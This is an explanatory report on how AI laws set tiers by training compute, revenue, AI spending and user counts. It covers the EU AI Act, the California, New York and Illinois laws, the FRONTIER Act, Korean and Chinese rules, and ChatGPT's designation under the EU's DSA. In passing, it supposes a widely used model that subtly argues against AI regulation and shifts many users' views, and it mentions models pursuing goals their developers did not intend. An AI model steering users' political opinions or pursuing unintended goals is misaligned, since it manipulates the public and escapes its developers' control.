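# How regulatory thresholds for AI models can account for international reach and open-weight release

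## What a threshold does, and why the reach of a model matters

A general-purpose AI model is trained on very large amounts of data and can carry out many different tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Laws that regulate such models use thresholds to place heavier duties on some than on others. A threshold is a measurable line, and a model, service or company that crosses it enters a higher tier, whose members all bear the same duties, such as testing a model for dangers or reporting serious incidents to an authority. Most thresholds for AI models so far measure the computation used in training and leave out the model's reach, meaning the number of people or organisations that use it in a given place and period. Reach is difficult to measure for a model with users in many countries, and more difficult still if the developer has published the model's weights (the trained parameters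 that produce its behaviour), because anyone can then download a copy and run it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that advised California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a fixed value and brings closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such a rule is attractive because it takes little effort to apply. A regulator cannot examine every model in depth, and a company needs to know beforehand whether it will have to comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out the thorough assessment only if it does (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

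A simple threshold will misclassify some models, because risk mostly rises by degrees and the quantity a regulator can measure is seldom the danger itself. The threshold can catch a harmless model, whose developer then pays for unnecessary tests, or miss a harmful one. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives an example of each for the computation threshold in the EU's AI Act. A model below it could still pose a systemic risk once someone builds it into critical infrastructure, and a model above it may pose none. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the legislator needs a measure that follows the danger more closely, or a second measure alongside the first.

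How much the errors matter depends on which duties the threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler recommend using crude measures to trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the authority and evaluating the model, and reserving burdensome, definitive duties for measures that track risk better. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold then has to do some paperwork and testing, and the test results can exempt it from further duties.

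### Automatic lines, presumptions and designations

Thresholds have different legal effects in different laws. When a threshold is automatic, the number alone determines whether it is met. California's statute on frontier models, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company can dispute the revenue figure, but it can't avoid the classification by arguing that its models are safe.

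A threshold that creates a presumption is more flexible. Once a model crosses it, the law treats a fact as established unless the company shows otherwise. The AI Act uses a presumption for its upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to this tier. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may submit arguments that the model does not pose systemic risk.

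A designation is a regulator's decision to place a named model, service or company in a tier. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the computation threshold, based on criteria that include the number of users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models it might designate.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, the European Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers". A company whose service meets the Act's numerical thresholds is presumed to qualify unless it can substantiate that exceptional circumstances apply, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the law. The Commission's decision on Apple's messaging service iMessage says that Apple notified it that iMessage met all the thresholds, but argued in the same filing that the service should be left out. The Commission designated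 Apple as a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023, and on 12 February 2024 it accepted that iMessage should be left out. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission rules in favour of Apple and Microsoft*. The thresholds alone would therefore have covered four services that the Commission chose to exclude after a closer look.

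In practice, presumption and designation differ in what happens if nobody acts. A company that meets a presumption is in the tier by default, while a company that only a designation can reach stays out until an official has gathered the evidence and signed a decision, which may take an understaffed authority a long time. Presumptions therefore suit quantities that companies can count themselves, and designation suits facts that need judgment. Assessing a model's reach can involve both counting and judgment, depending on how people access the model.

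### Three ways to use a model

Most people use AI models through a chat interface such as ChatGPT. The company that runs the interface usually requires an account, and it can see how many accounts are active, which model answered them and roughly which country they are in. It can count visitors without an account by their internet addresses, though this is slightly less accurate because one person may use several. The company can also refuse a request, close an account, or replace the model for everyone at once.

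An application programming interface (API) lets software send input to a model over a network and receive its output. If a model is API-only, outside software can use it only in this way, and the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners. Callers nearly always need a key tied to an account, so the operator knows its customers and can cut them off, but it knows much less about the people using the model through each account. A single account may belong to a researcher running an experiment, or to a company whose app offers the model to a million people in countries where the developer has no business. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, conclude that counting API accounts alone would understate a model's reach, sometimes substantially, and by an amount that is hard to estimate.

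The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download and run. After that, the developer sees very little of how the model is used and cannot recall the copies. Download counts on a public repository do not show the number of users, because one copy may serve a whole company and another may never be run. Downloaders can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further, although Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that controls a platform applies from outside can persist.

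These routes overlap. A host is a company that runs a model, its own or another's, and gives users access to it. For example, Replicate offers access to Meta's open-weight Llama models, and Amazon's Bedrock offers access to Anthropic's Claude, whose weights are not public. The host then holds the usage records, so a law that requires information only from developers will miss them. Ansari points out that the developer who trains a model is often not the company that runs it for users. Existing thresholds are based on the developer and the training run, and do not account for this.

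### Training compute as the first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed. Developers plan such runs carefully and can estimate the total before they begin. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers.

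Compute is only indirectly related to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability, which in turn tends to bring greater risk. Because each of these relationships is weak, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy and would use it only as an initial filter, to select models for closer scrutiny. The relationships have weakened further since they wrote. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe models that gain ability by using more computation while they answer, and others that learn from data another model generated, so the official compute count captures less of what makes a model capable. They still regard compute as the best measure available before release, and recommend it for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

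Training compute does not measure how widely a model is used, because the developer knows the figure before the model has any users. Suppose two models are each trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and one has 200 million users in forty countries while the other sits unused on a laboratory server. A compute threshold puts both in the same tier. A third model, trained with a tenth of that compute but installed on every phone of a popular brand, falls outside that tier.

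Whether a count of users would do better depends on the risk. Heim and Koessler consider the number of users a good indicator of accident risk and, to some extent, of misuse risk, since a larger public contains more people with bad intentions. It may indicate little about the risk from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, and nothing about the risk from thieves who steal the weights before release. They also rate user numbers as easy to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on the machine-learning conference's possible role in regulation, gives nearly the opposite assessment: compute is reliable to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk, while usage statistics can capture risk well but may be difficult to collect. Much of this disagreement disappears once the access route is known, because the operator of a chat service already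 has the count, while nobody has it for downloaded weights.

### Capability risk and reach risk

In a study written as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk to argue for counting reach. Capability risk comes from what the most advanced models may enable, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, and a single user can be enough to cause the harm. Reach risk exists only when a particular model is widely used.

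The mechanism they have in mind is slow. Chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is framed. Suppose a model has a slight political slant and tends to argue against AI regulation when someone asks about it. Most users will not notice, and few will change their minds. If, for illustration, one in a thousand does, a model with 5,000 users changes five minds, a negligible number. A model with 50 million users changes 50,000, all in the same direction, on a question that voters may have to decide. Ordinary persuasion differs because it comes from many advisers with different leanings, whose effects partly cancel out.

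Their other examples are similar: a model that uses gender stereotypes when it writes stories, one that treats American customs as the norm everywhere, and one that misinforms people about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can have such biases, even if it is not at the technological frontier, so a compute threshold is a poor way to find them.

Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe, and that its harms are likely to be less severe than those feared from frontier capabilities. But they argue that experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are, whereas models already have enormous numbers of users, so reach risks are "almost certainly materialising right now". That wording is strong for a claim that rests on reasoning, since the study cites no measurement of opinion shifting because of a widely used model. Small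 effects could plausibly accumulate, but how large they are remains unknown. The two dangers do seem to call for different tests, because reach risks arise from ordinary, well-meant use, and testing a model's knowledge of pathogens does not reveal its political leanings.

### The case against a reach test

Röttger and colleagues list the main objections to a reach test but do not weigh them. The test would extend the upper tier to widely used models with weaker capabilities, leaving less attention for what many consider the most critical dangers. It would also require a regulator to employ both security experts and experts in effects on society. The companion study by Erben and colleagues supports this worry. It advises raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one catches too many models for the authority to assess thoroughly, including older ones that probably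 pose no systemic risk. Carey puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at around twenty-five in 2025. A reach test would give the authority more models to assess.

The length of the second list is uncertain. Röttger and colleagues expect usage to be concentrated in a few models and would set the reach threshold in the millions of users. Many of the most popular models probably exceed the compute threshold already. If nearly all of them do, a reach test would add little work and little protection. The test is useful only if some popular models fall below the compute threshold, and regulators can only guess how many do until hosts report user numbers for each model.

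The burden on such models is a harder problem, because a company with a modest model and a successful app would take on duties that legislators designed for frontier laboratories. In the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, the document meant to spell out those duties, the four main risks all stem from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democratic processes are listed among further risks for possible consideration. Some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would not make its answers less biased. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties are general enough to cover such risks, since a required report on a model's risks can include tests for bias. A lighter set of duties for models that qualify by reach alone would answer the objection better, though it would add another tier to the law.

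Röttger and colleagues also expect rules aimed at bias to draw more opposition in places where people regard it as a political question rather than a technical one. Because a model acquires users only after release, a reach test cannot trigger duties that a developer has to fulfil earlier, such as care in choosing training data.

A count of users also misses the harm that a model with few users can cause. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave out models deployed in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, where the place of use matters more than the number of users. A model that advises forty engineers in the control room of an electricity grid would add almost nothing to any count of reach, yet one bad recommendation could cut off a city's power. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, and these rules apply however many people use the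 system.

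## How AI laws set tiers by users, revenue and spending

Under the AI Act, the European Commission considers the number of users when deciding whether to designate a model, though this carries less legal weight than training compute. American laws on frontier models use the developer's revenue instead, and a bill before Congress adds the developer's spending on AI. South Korea and China count the people who use a service. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with the AI Act and other approaches up to June 2026, describes growing agreement on the broad outline of such laws and continuing disagreement over definitions and scope. Much of that disagreement shows in the thresholds, because the same company can be in the strictest tier of one law and entirely outside another.

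### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model and the people who use their products.

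Read strictly, the definition gives reach a secondary role. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million European users has wide reach, but its risks can't be specific to frontier capabilities that it lacks. The Act's recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, give reach more weight. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, and recital 111 treats a significant impact on the market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Recitals aren't binding, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the EU's 2026 amendments of the Act, explains. If the Commission designated a weak but popular model, it could therefore cite the recitals to defend its decision, while the developer could cite the definition to contest it.

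Article 51 presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, which already places most developers' models in the tier. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission, starting as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. If the Commission accepts a developer's arguments against the classification, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so submitting weak arguments does not delay them.

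Wide reach may bring a model into the systemic-risk tier, but it is doubtful that having few users can take one out. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models first allow a developer to argue that its model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons" than a lack of frontier capabilities, but then limit that argument to models that do lack such capabilities. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses it to only twenty customers therefore cannot count on leaving the tier.

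The tier below covers many more models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, although they allow exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of upper-tier models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

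### The presumption at 10,000 business users

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision. Criteria (a) to (e) describe the model itself: its number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on capability tests. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once the model "has been made available" to 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

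The presumption in criterion (f) has a weaker legal effect than the one for compute. A developer whose model passes 10,000 business users does not have to notify the Commission. The model is only presumed to have a high impact through its reach, which is one of the criteria the Commission weighs before deciding whether to designate it. If a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and 12,000 European businesses use it, the company stays in the lower tier unless the Commission learns how many businesses use the model, considers the other criteria and designates it.

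The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 registered business users is also low. The EU has more than 30 million enterprises, so a model would reach the threshold if fewer than one in 3,000 of them were registered users. The Digital Markets Act, the competition law for gatekeepers, uses the same number, but it counts only business users active during the year and also requires 45 million monthly end users. The AI Act has neither condition and does not define "registered" or "business user".

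It is unclear whether a business counts only if it has an account with the developer, or also if it has one with a cloud host that offers the model or a software company whose product contains it. For example, if 6,000 European companies have accounts with a developer and 7,000 use the same model through a host, counting only the developer's accounts puts the model well below the threshold. The combined total is between 7,000 and 13,000, depending on how many companies appear on both lists, and neither operator can work out the overlap alone. An account is also weak evidence of use, because a company that signed up for a free trial and never returned is still registered.

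"Made available" is even harder to interpret, since it could refer to an offer or to actual use. If an offer is enough, a model meets the threshold as soon as a cloud company with 200,000 European business customers adds it to its catalogue, even if only a dozen of them ever try it. The Commission's description of placing a model on the market tends to support this broad reading, because it covers the first availability through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. But that description is for determining when the Act begins to apply to a model, not for counting users, and a presumption about impact makes more sense if somebody uses the model.

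The readings can give very different counts for open-weight models. If a developer puts weights on a public website that requires no login, every business in the EU can download them but none has registered, so the count is either zero or every business in the EU. Neither figure is informative. A repository that requires an account would produce a list of names, but the list would omit businesses that got a copy from somebody else.

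The criterion also gives every business the same weight. A bank that uses a model to run customer service for three million people counts once, and so does a self-employed translator with a business account. Criterion (g) could correct for this if the bank's customers counted as registered end-users of the model, but they are registered with the bank and may not know which model answers them.

Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's questions and answers explain the designation power but don't name any designated models, link to a list or explain how to count business users. A company with close to 10,000 business users therefore can't use them to tell whether it has crossed the threshold. The 2026 amendments postponed dates for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office, the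 Commission's department for AI, new enforcement powers.

### Revenue in the American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and all three use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. A company counts as a frontier developer if it exceeds the compute threshold, which is ten times the EU's, and as a large developer if it also exceeds the revenue threshold.

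California's law, SB 53, counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in the developer's later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. It also adds up the revenue of a whole corporate group. Counsel Stack's copy of the law defines an affiliate as any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, so a parent company cannot avoid the large tier by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with little income.

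According to a summary of the law on the legal commentary site JD Supra, every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use and the languages it supports. A large developer must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces such risks, and review it every year.

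New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, which brought the law close to California's. The two laws still differ in some duties. For example, a developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and normally 15 days in California.

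The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires a framework, which must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, the security of unreleased weights and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

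Revenue is a practical measure because companies already keep audited accounts, and one with half a billion dollars in annual revenue can afford a compliance department. But it is a poor measure of reach. California's definition of a large frontier developer counts revenue from any country and any line of business. A large retail group that trained a frontier model for its own warehouses would therefore qualify even if no outsider used the model, whereas a start-up with $200 million in revenue and 50 million users would not. Giving away a model's weights brings in no revenue, so a developer can gain users worldwide without getting closer to the threshold. Revenue tests can also miss small developers of dangerous models, which is a problem for any rule that requires developers to meet a revenue threshold as well as another threshold.

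California's law counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, which also delays coverage. A company that earned $300 million in 2025 and $4 billion in 2026 would not be a large developer until January 2027, even though it may have passed $500 million in annual revenue early in 2026. In an industry growing this fast, a model's most important releases can happen before then.

One state bill, Utah's HB 286, added a count of users to the same compute and revenue thresholds. Large developers, as defined by compute and revenue, would have had to publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks. Because everyday conversations with chatbots might also harm children, the bill required a child protection plan for chatbots that had 1 million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill passed a House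 committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law that adopted the states' revenue threshold. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected the draft to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The sponsors later split it into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the one on catastrophic risk as H.R. 9925, which replaced the single revenue threshold with a more elaborate test.

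The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates both had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier raises these thresholds to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Companies repeat the revenue and spending test on the first day of every month.

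$50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about one-thirtieth of the states' threshold. The bill's revenue requirement for the large tier is therefore so low that spending will usually determine whether a laboratory falls in that tier. Spending is a sensible addition because a laboratory may spend investors' money on training for years before it has much to sell. The monthly test also shortens the delay in California's law.

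Three hypothetical companies show how developers are classified in California and under the federal bill. A retail group with $40 billion in annual revenue has spent $600 million on AI and trained one frontier model. It is a large developer in California, but it stays in the federal bill's lowest tier because it has spent less than $1 billion. An AI company that earns $400 million a year and has spent $3 billion over three years is large under the bill but not in California. A research laboratory has spent $4 billion but earned only $12 million because it keeps its models for internal use. It is not large under either set of rules, although its models may be as capable as any other developer's.

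The spending figure covers the cost of developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. The definition does not mention the cost of running a model for users. Two companies that spend the same amount on development therefore have the same spending figure, even if one serves 500 million people and the other 5,000. The bill also does not count users, in the United States or abroad. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations "according to what a system can do", but the bill's tiers depend on computation and money, and no test of a model's abilities changes a developer's tier.

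Each tier would keep the duties of the tiers below it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also publish and follow a framework, register with the Under Secretary and undergo an annual audit. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, to assess their safety work continuously.

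The two kinds of inspection have similar names but check different things. For a large developer, the auditor certifies only that the company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. For a very large developer, one above the $10 billion line, the verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and reports to the government every six months, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, explains.

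The bill's strongest power applies to developers of any size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaches of the reporting and auditing rules. Small developers would be exempt from routine inspection, so the government would have less information about their models and might not notice an emergency in time.

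The FRONTIER Act gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which it defines as a significant change in deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model it has offered through an API for six months. If the release counts as a substantial modification, the developer must publish a new transparency report, even though the model has not changed. But the release does not move the developer into a higher tier, and the number of people who download the weights does not affect the bill's figures.

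The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years, taking into account more efficient algorithms and hardware. Those advances make training cheaper, which brings more companies within reach of 10^26 operations and may justify a higher compute threshold. They also let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, which would justify a lower one, but lowering the threshold would require a new act of Congress. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold in either direction.

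The July text of Trahan's bill would have barred states from imposing their own new obligations on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors largely without people.

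None of these accounts mentions a change in the compute, revenue or spending figures. The revision would still change their practical effect, because state and federal thresholds would both apply. The retail group in the example above would have only the lightest federal duties but would remain a large developer in California. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version and that it now has two rival bills. None of the three bills is law. One of the rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.

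### Counting users in South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses revenue and user counts to decide which foreign companies need a representative in the country. Under the Act's enforcement decree, a company without an address or place of business in Korea must appoint one if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million), or it averaged at least 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative deals with the authorities on the company's behalf, for example by submitting the results of its safety measures.

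A company has to meet only one of the Korean tests, so a free service with no income can qualify through its users, and a specialised service with few users can qualify through its sales. Each test added to the Korean law therefore widens the group of covered companies. The American laws require a company to meet every test, so adding one narrows the tier. The Korean duty is also much lighter, and a company that is wrongly classified as covered pays only for a local representative.

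A daily average gives frequent use more weight than a monthly count does. A service with 10 million Korean users who each open it on three days a month averages 1 million users a day and just meets the test. If the same people opened it once a month, it would reach as many people but average only about 330,000 a day, well short of the test. The daily figure is probably the better guide for harms that build up through repeated conversations.

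The Korean decree imposes safety duties, such as identifying and reducing risks over a model's life, on advanced systems, which it identifies by training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP and by conditions about their technology and effects. It uses the number of users to identify the foreign companies that Korean officials need to contact.

China has proposed user thresholds for services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, such as companion chatbots. Under draft rules issued in December 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment and report the result to the provincial authority once the service has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A provider would also need an assessment when it launches such a service, adds human-like functions or makes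 major changes through new technology, so a service that reached a user threshold after launch would need another assessment.

Letting a service qualify by either registered or active users solves a problem that the AI Act leaves open. A service with 150,000 active users qualifies even if it has few dormant accounts, and one with 1 million accounts qualifies even if most of their owners no longer use it, which is useful to a regulator that is also worried about stored conversations. The thresholds are also far below those in the Korean decree, perhaps because emotional dependence can harm a person regardless of how many others use the service.

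Both countries count the users of a service, so it matters little where the model came from. A company that builds a companion chatbot on downloaded open weights has to count its users just as it would if it had trained the model itself. This method misses people who run the weights on their own computers, because they have no provider to count them. It also doesn't give a total for a model that powers fifty services, each slightly below the threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines, similarly counts a service's users.

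The table compares the main thresholds. For the American laws it gives the conditions for the large tiers.

| Law | What it measures | Number | Domestic or worldwide | Attaches to | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Compute used anywhere, for models on the EU market | Model | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
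| EU AI Act, Annex XIII(f) | Registered business users | At least 10,000 | Businesses established in the EU | Model | None automatically; the same duties as above, except notification, if the Commission designates the model |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute and annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million | No geographic limit | Company | Published framework, transparency reports with risk summaries, incident reports |
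| New York, RAISE Act | Training compute and annual revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million | No domestic revenue requirement | Company | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Training compute and annual revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million | No domestic revenue requirement | Company | Framework with annual review, third-party assessment, transparency reports |
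| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill), large tier | Training compute; revenue and AI spending over 36 months | More than 10^26 operations, more than $50 million and at least $1 billion | Interstate and foreign commerce | Company | Published framework, registration, annual compliance audit, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill), very large tier | Training compute; revenue and AI spending over 36 months | More than 10^26 operations, more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Interstate and foreign commerce | Company | All duties of the large tier, plus continuous independent verification |
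| South Korea, AI Basic Act, rule for foreign companies | Total revenue, AI revenue or daily users | 1 trillion won, 10 billion won or 1 million users | Users in Korea; total revenue of the company | Company | Representative in Korea |
| China, draft rules on human-like services (December 2025) | Registered or monthly active users | 1 million registered or 100,000 active | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Service | Security assessment and report to the provincial authority |

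## How EU platform law counts users, and why it now covers ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on how online services deal with illegal content and other harms to their users. Like the Korean and Chinese rules, it relies on the number of people who use a service, which providers have had to publish since February 2023. Legislators wrote it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. In August 2026 the European Commission applied the DSA's user threshold to ChatGPT, which became the first AI chatbot in the law's upper tier.

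### From a published count to heavier duties

Providers of online platforms and search engines publish their average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU, calculated over six months, at least twice a year. The threshold is 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission to adjust the threshold if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5 percent.

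A service that reaches 45 million users enters the upper tier only once the European Commission designates it as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". The company first has ten working days to comment on the Commission's preliminary findings. According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), officials may use data other than the company's published count, provided that they respect the company's right to be heard. The heavier duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation.

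The Commission can end a designation once a service has stayed below 45 million users for a whole year, as Search Engine Journal explains. This keeps a service near the threshold from entering or leaving the tier with every new count. The Commission ended the designation of the adult video site Stripchat on 27 May 2025, and the site's extra duties lapsed four months later.

### Who counts as an active recipient

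On a platform, an active recipient is anyone who asks the platform to host information or who sees information that it hosts. A shopper who scrolls through a marketplace without logging in or buying anything counts, and so do the sellers and advertisers. On a search engine, people count only if they submit a query and see results. Opening the home page is not enough, as ten Thije and van Hoboken point out in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*. Owners of the websites in the index do not count either. The search engine rule thus covers only direct interaction, in which someone sends input to a service and receives its output.

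Only people who are in the EU when they use the service count, though it is unclear how to treat someone who hides their location with a virtual private network. A provider should count each person once, even if they use several devices or web addresses. But the DSA doesn't permit providers to track people for this purpose, so a service that people can use without an account will count some of them twice. If everyone visited from both a phone and a computer and the provider could not match the two, the service would reach the threshold with half as many people. Providers may exclude bots that they have the technical means to recognise.

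There is no official method for counting users. The DSA lets the Commission set one in a delegated act, a binding rule that fills in the details of a law, but it had not done so by November 2026. The Commission did use a common method to calculate the fees the largest platforms pay for their supervision. The EU's General Court annulled the resulting fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had adopted the method through the wrong legal procedure, eucrim reports.

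### The designation of ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT search, the feature that answers questions with information from the web. It reported 11.2 million monthly users in the EU as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The next count, published in October 2025, was 120.4 million, well over twice the threshold. The count rose to 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The latest count on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page is 185.6 million, for the six months to September 2026.

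The extra duties apply from January 2027, more than fourteen months after OpenAI first reported a user count above the threshold. In the meantime, that count grew by more than half. The DSA gives services four months to comply, and the Commission spent most of the remaining time deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is.

Classifying ChatGPT under the DSA was difficult because the law mainly covers services that store, pass on or organise other people's content, and a chatbot writes its own. The European Commission's very short published reasoning, in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine,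 2026) notes that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT has been able to do this since it gained access to the web. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) had argued for the same classification because the law should look at what a service does, even if it returns a written answer instead of a list of links.

The legal scholar Tobias Mast also considers the classification reasonable, but warns in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that some of the DSA's provisions don't fit a chatbot well. For example, a designated service with a recommender system must offer a version that does not rely on profiling users. On a social network the recommender system is the feed, but Il Sole 24 Ore observes that it is unclear when a chatbot has one.

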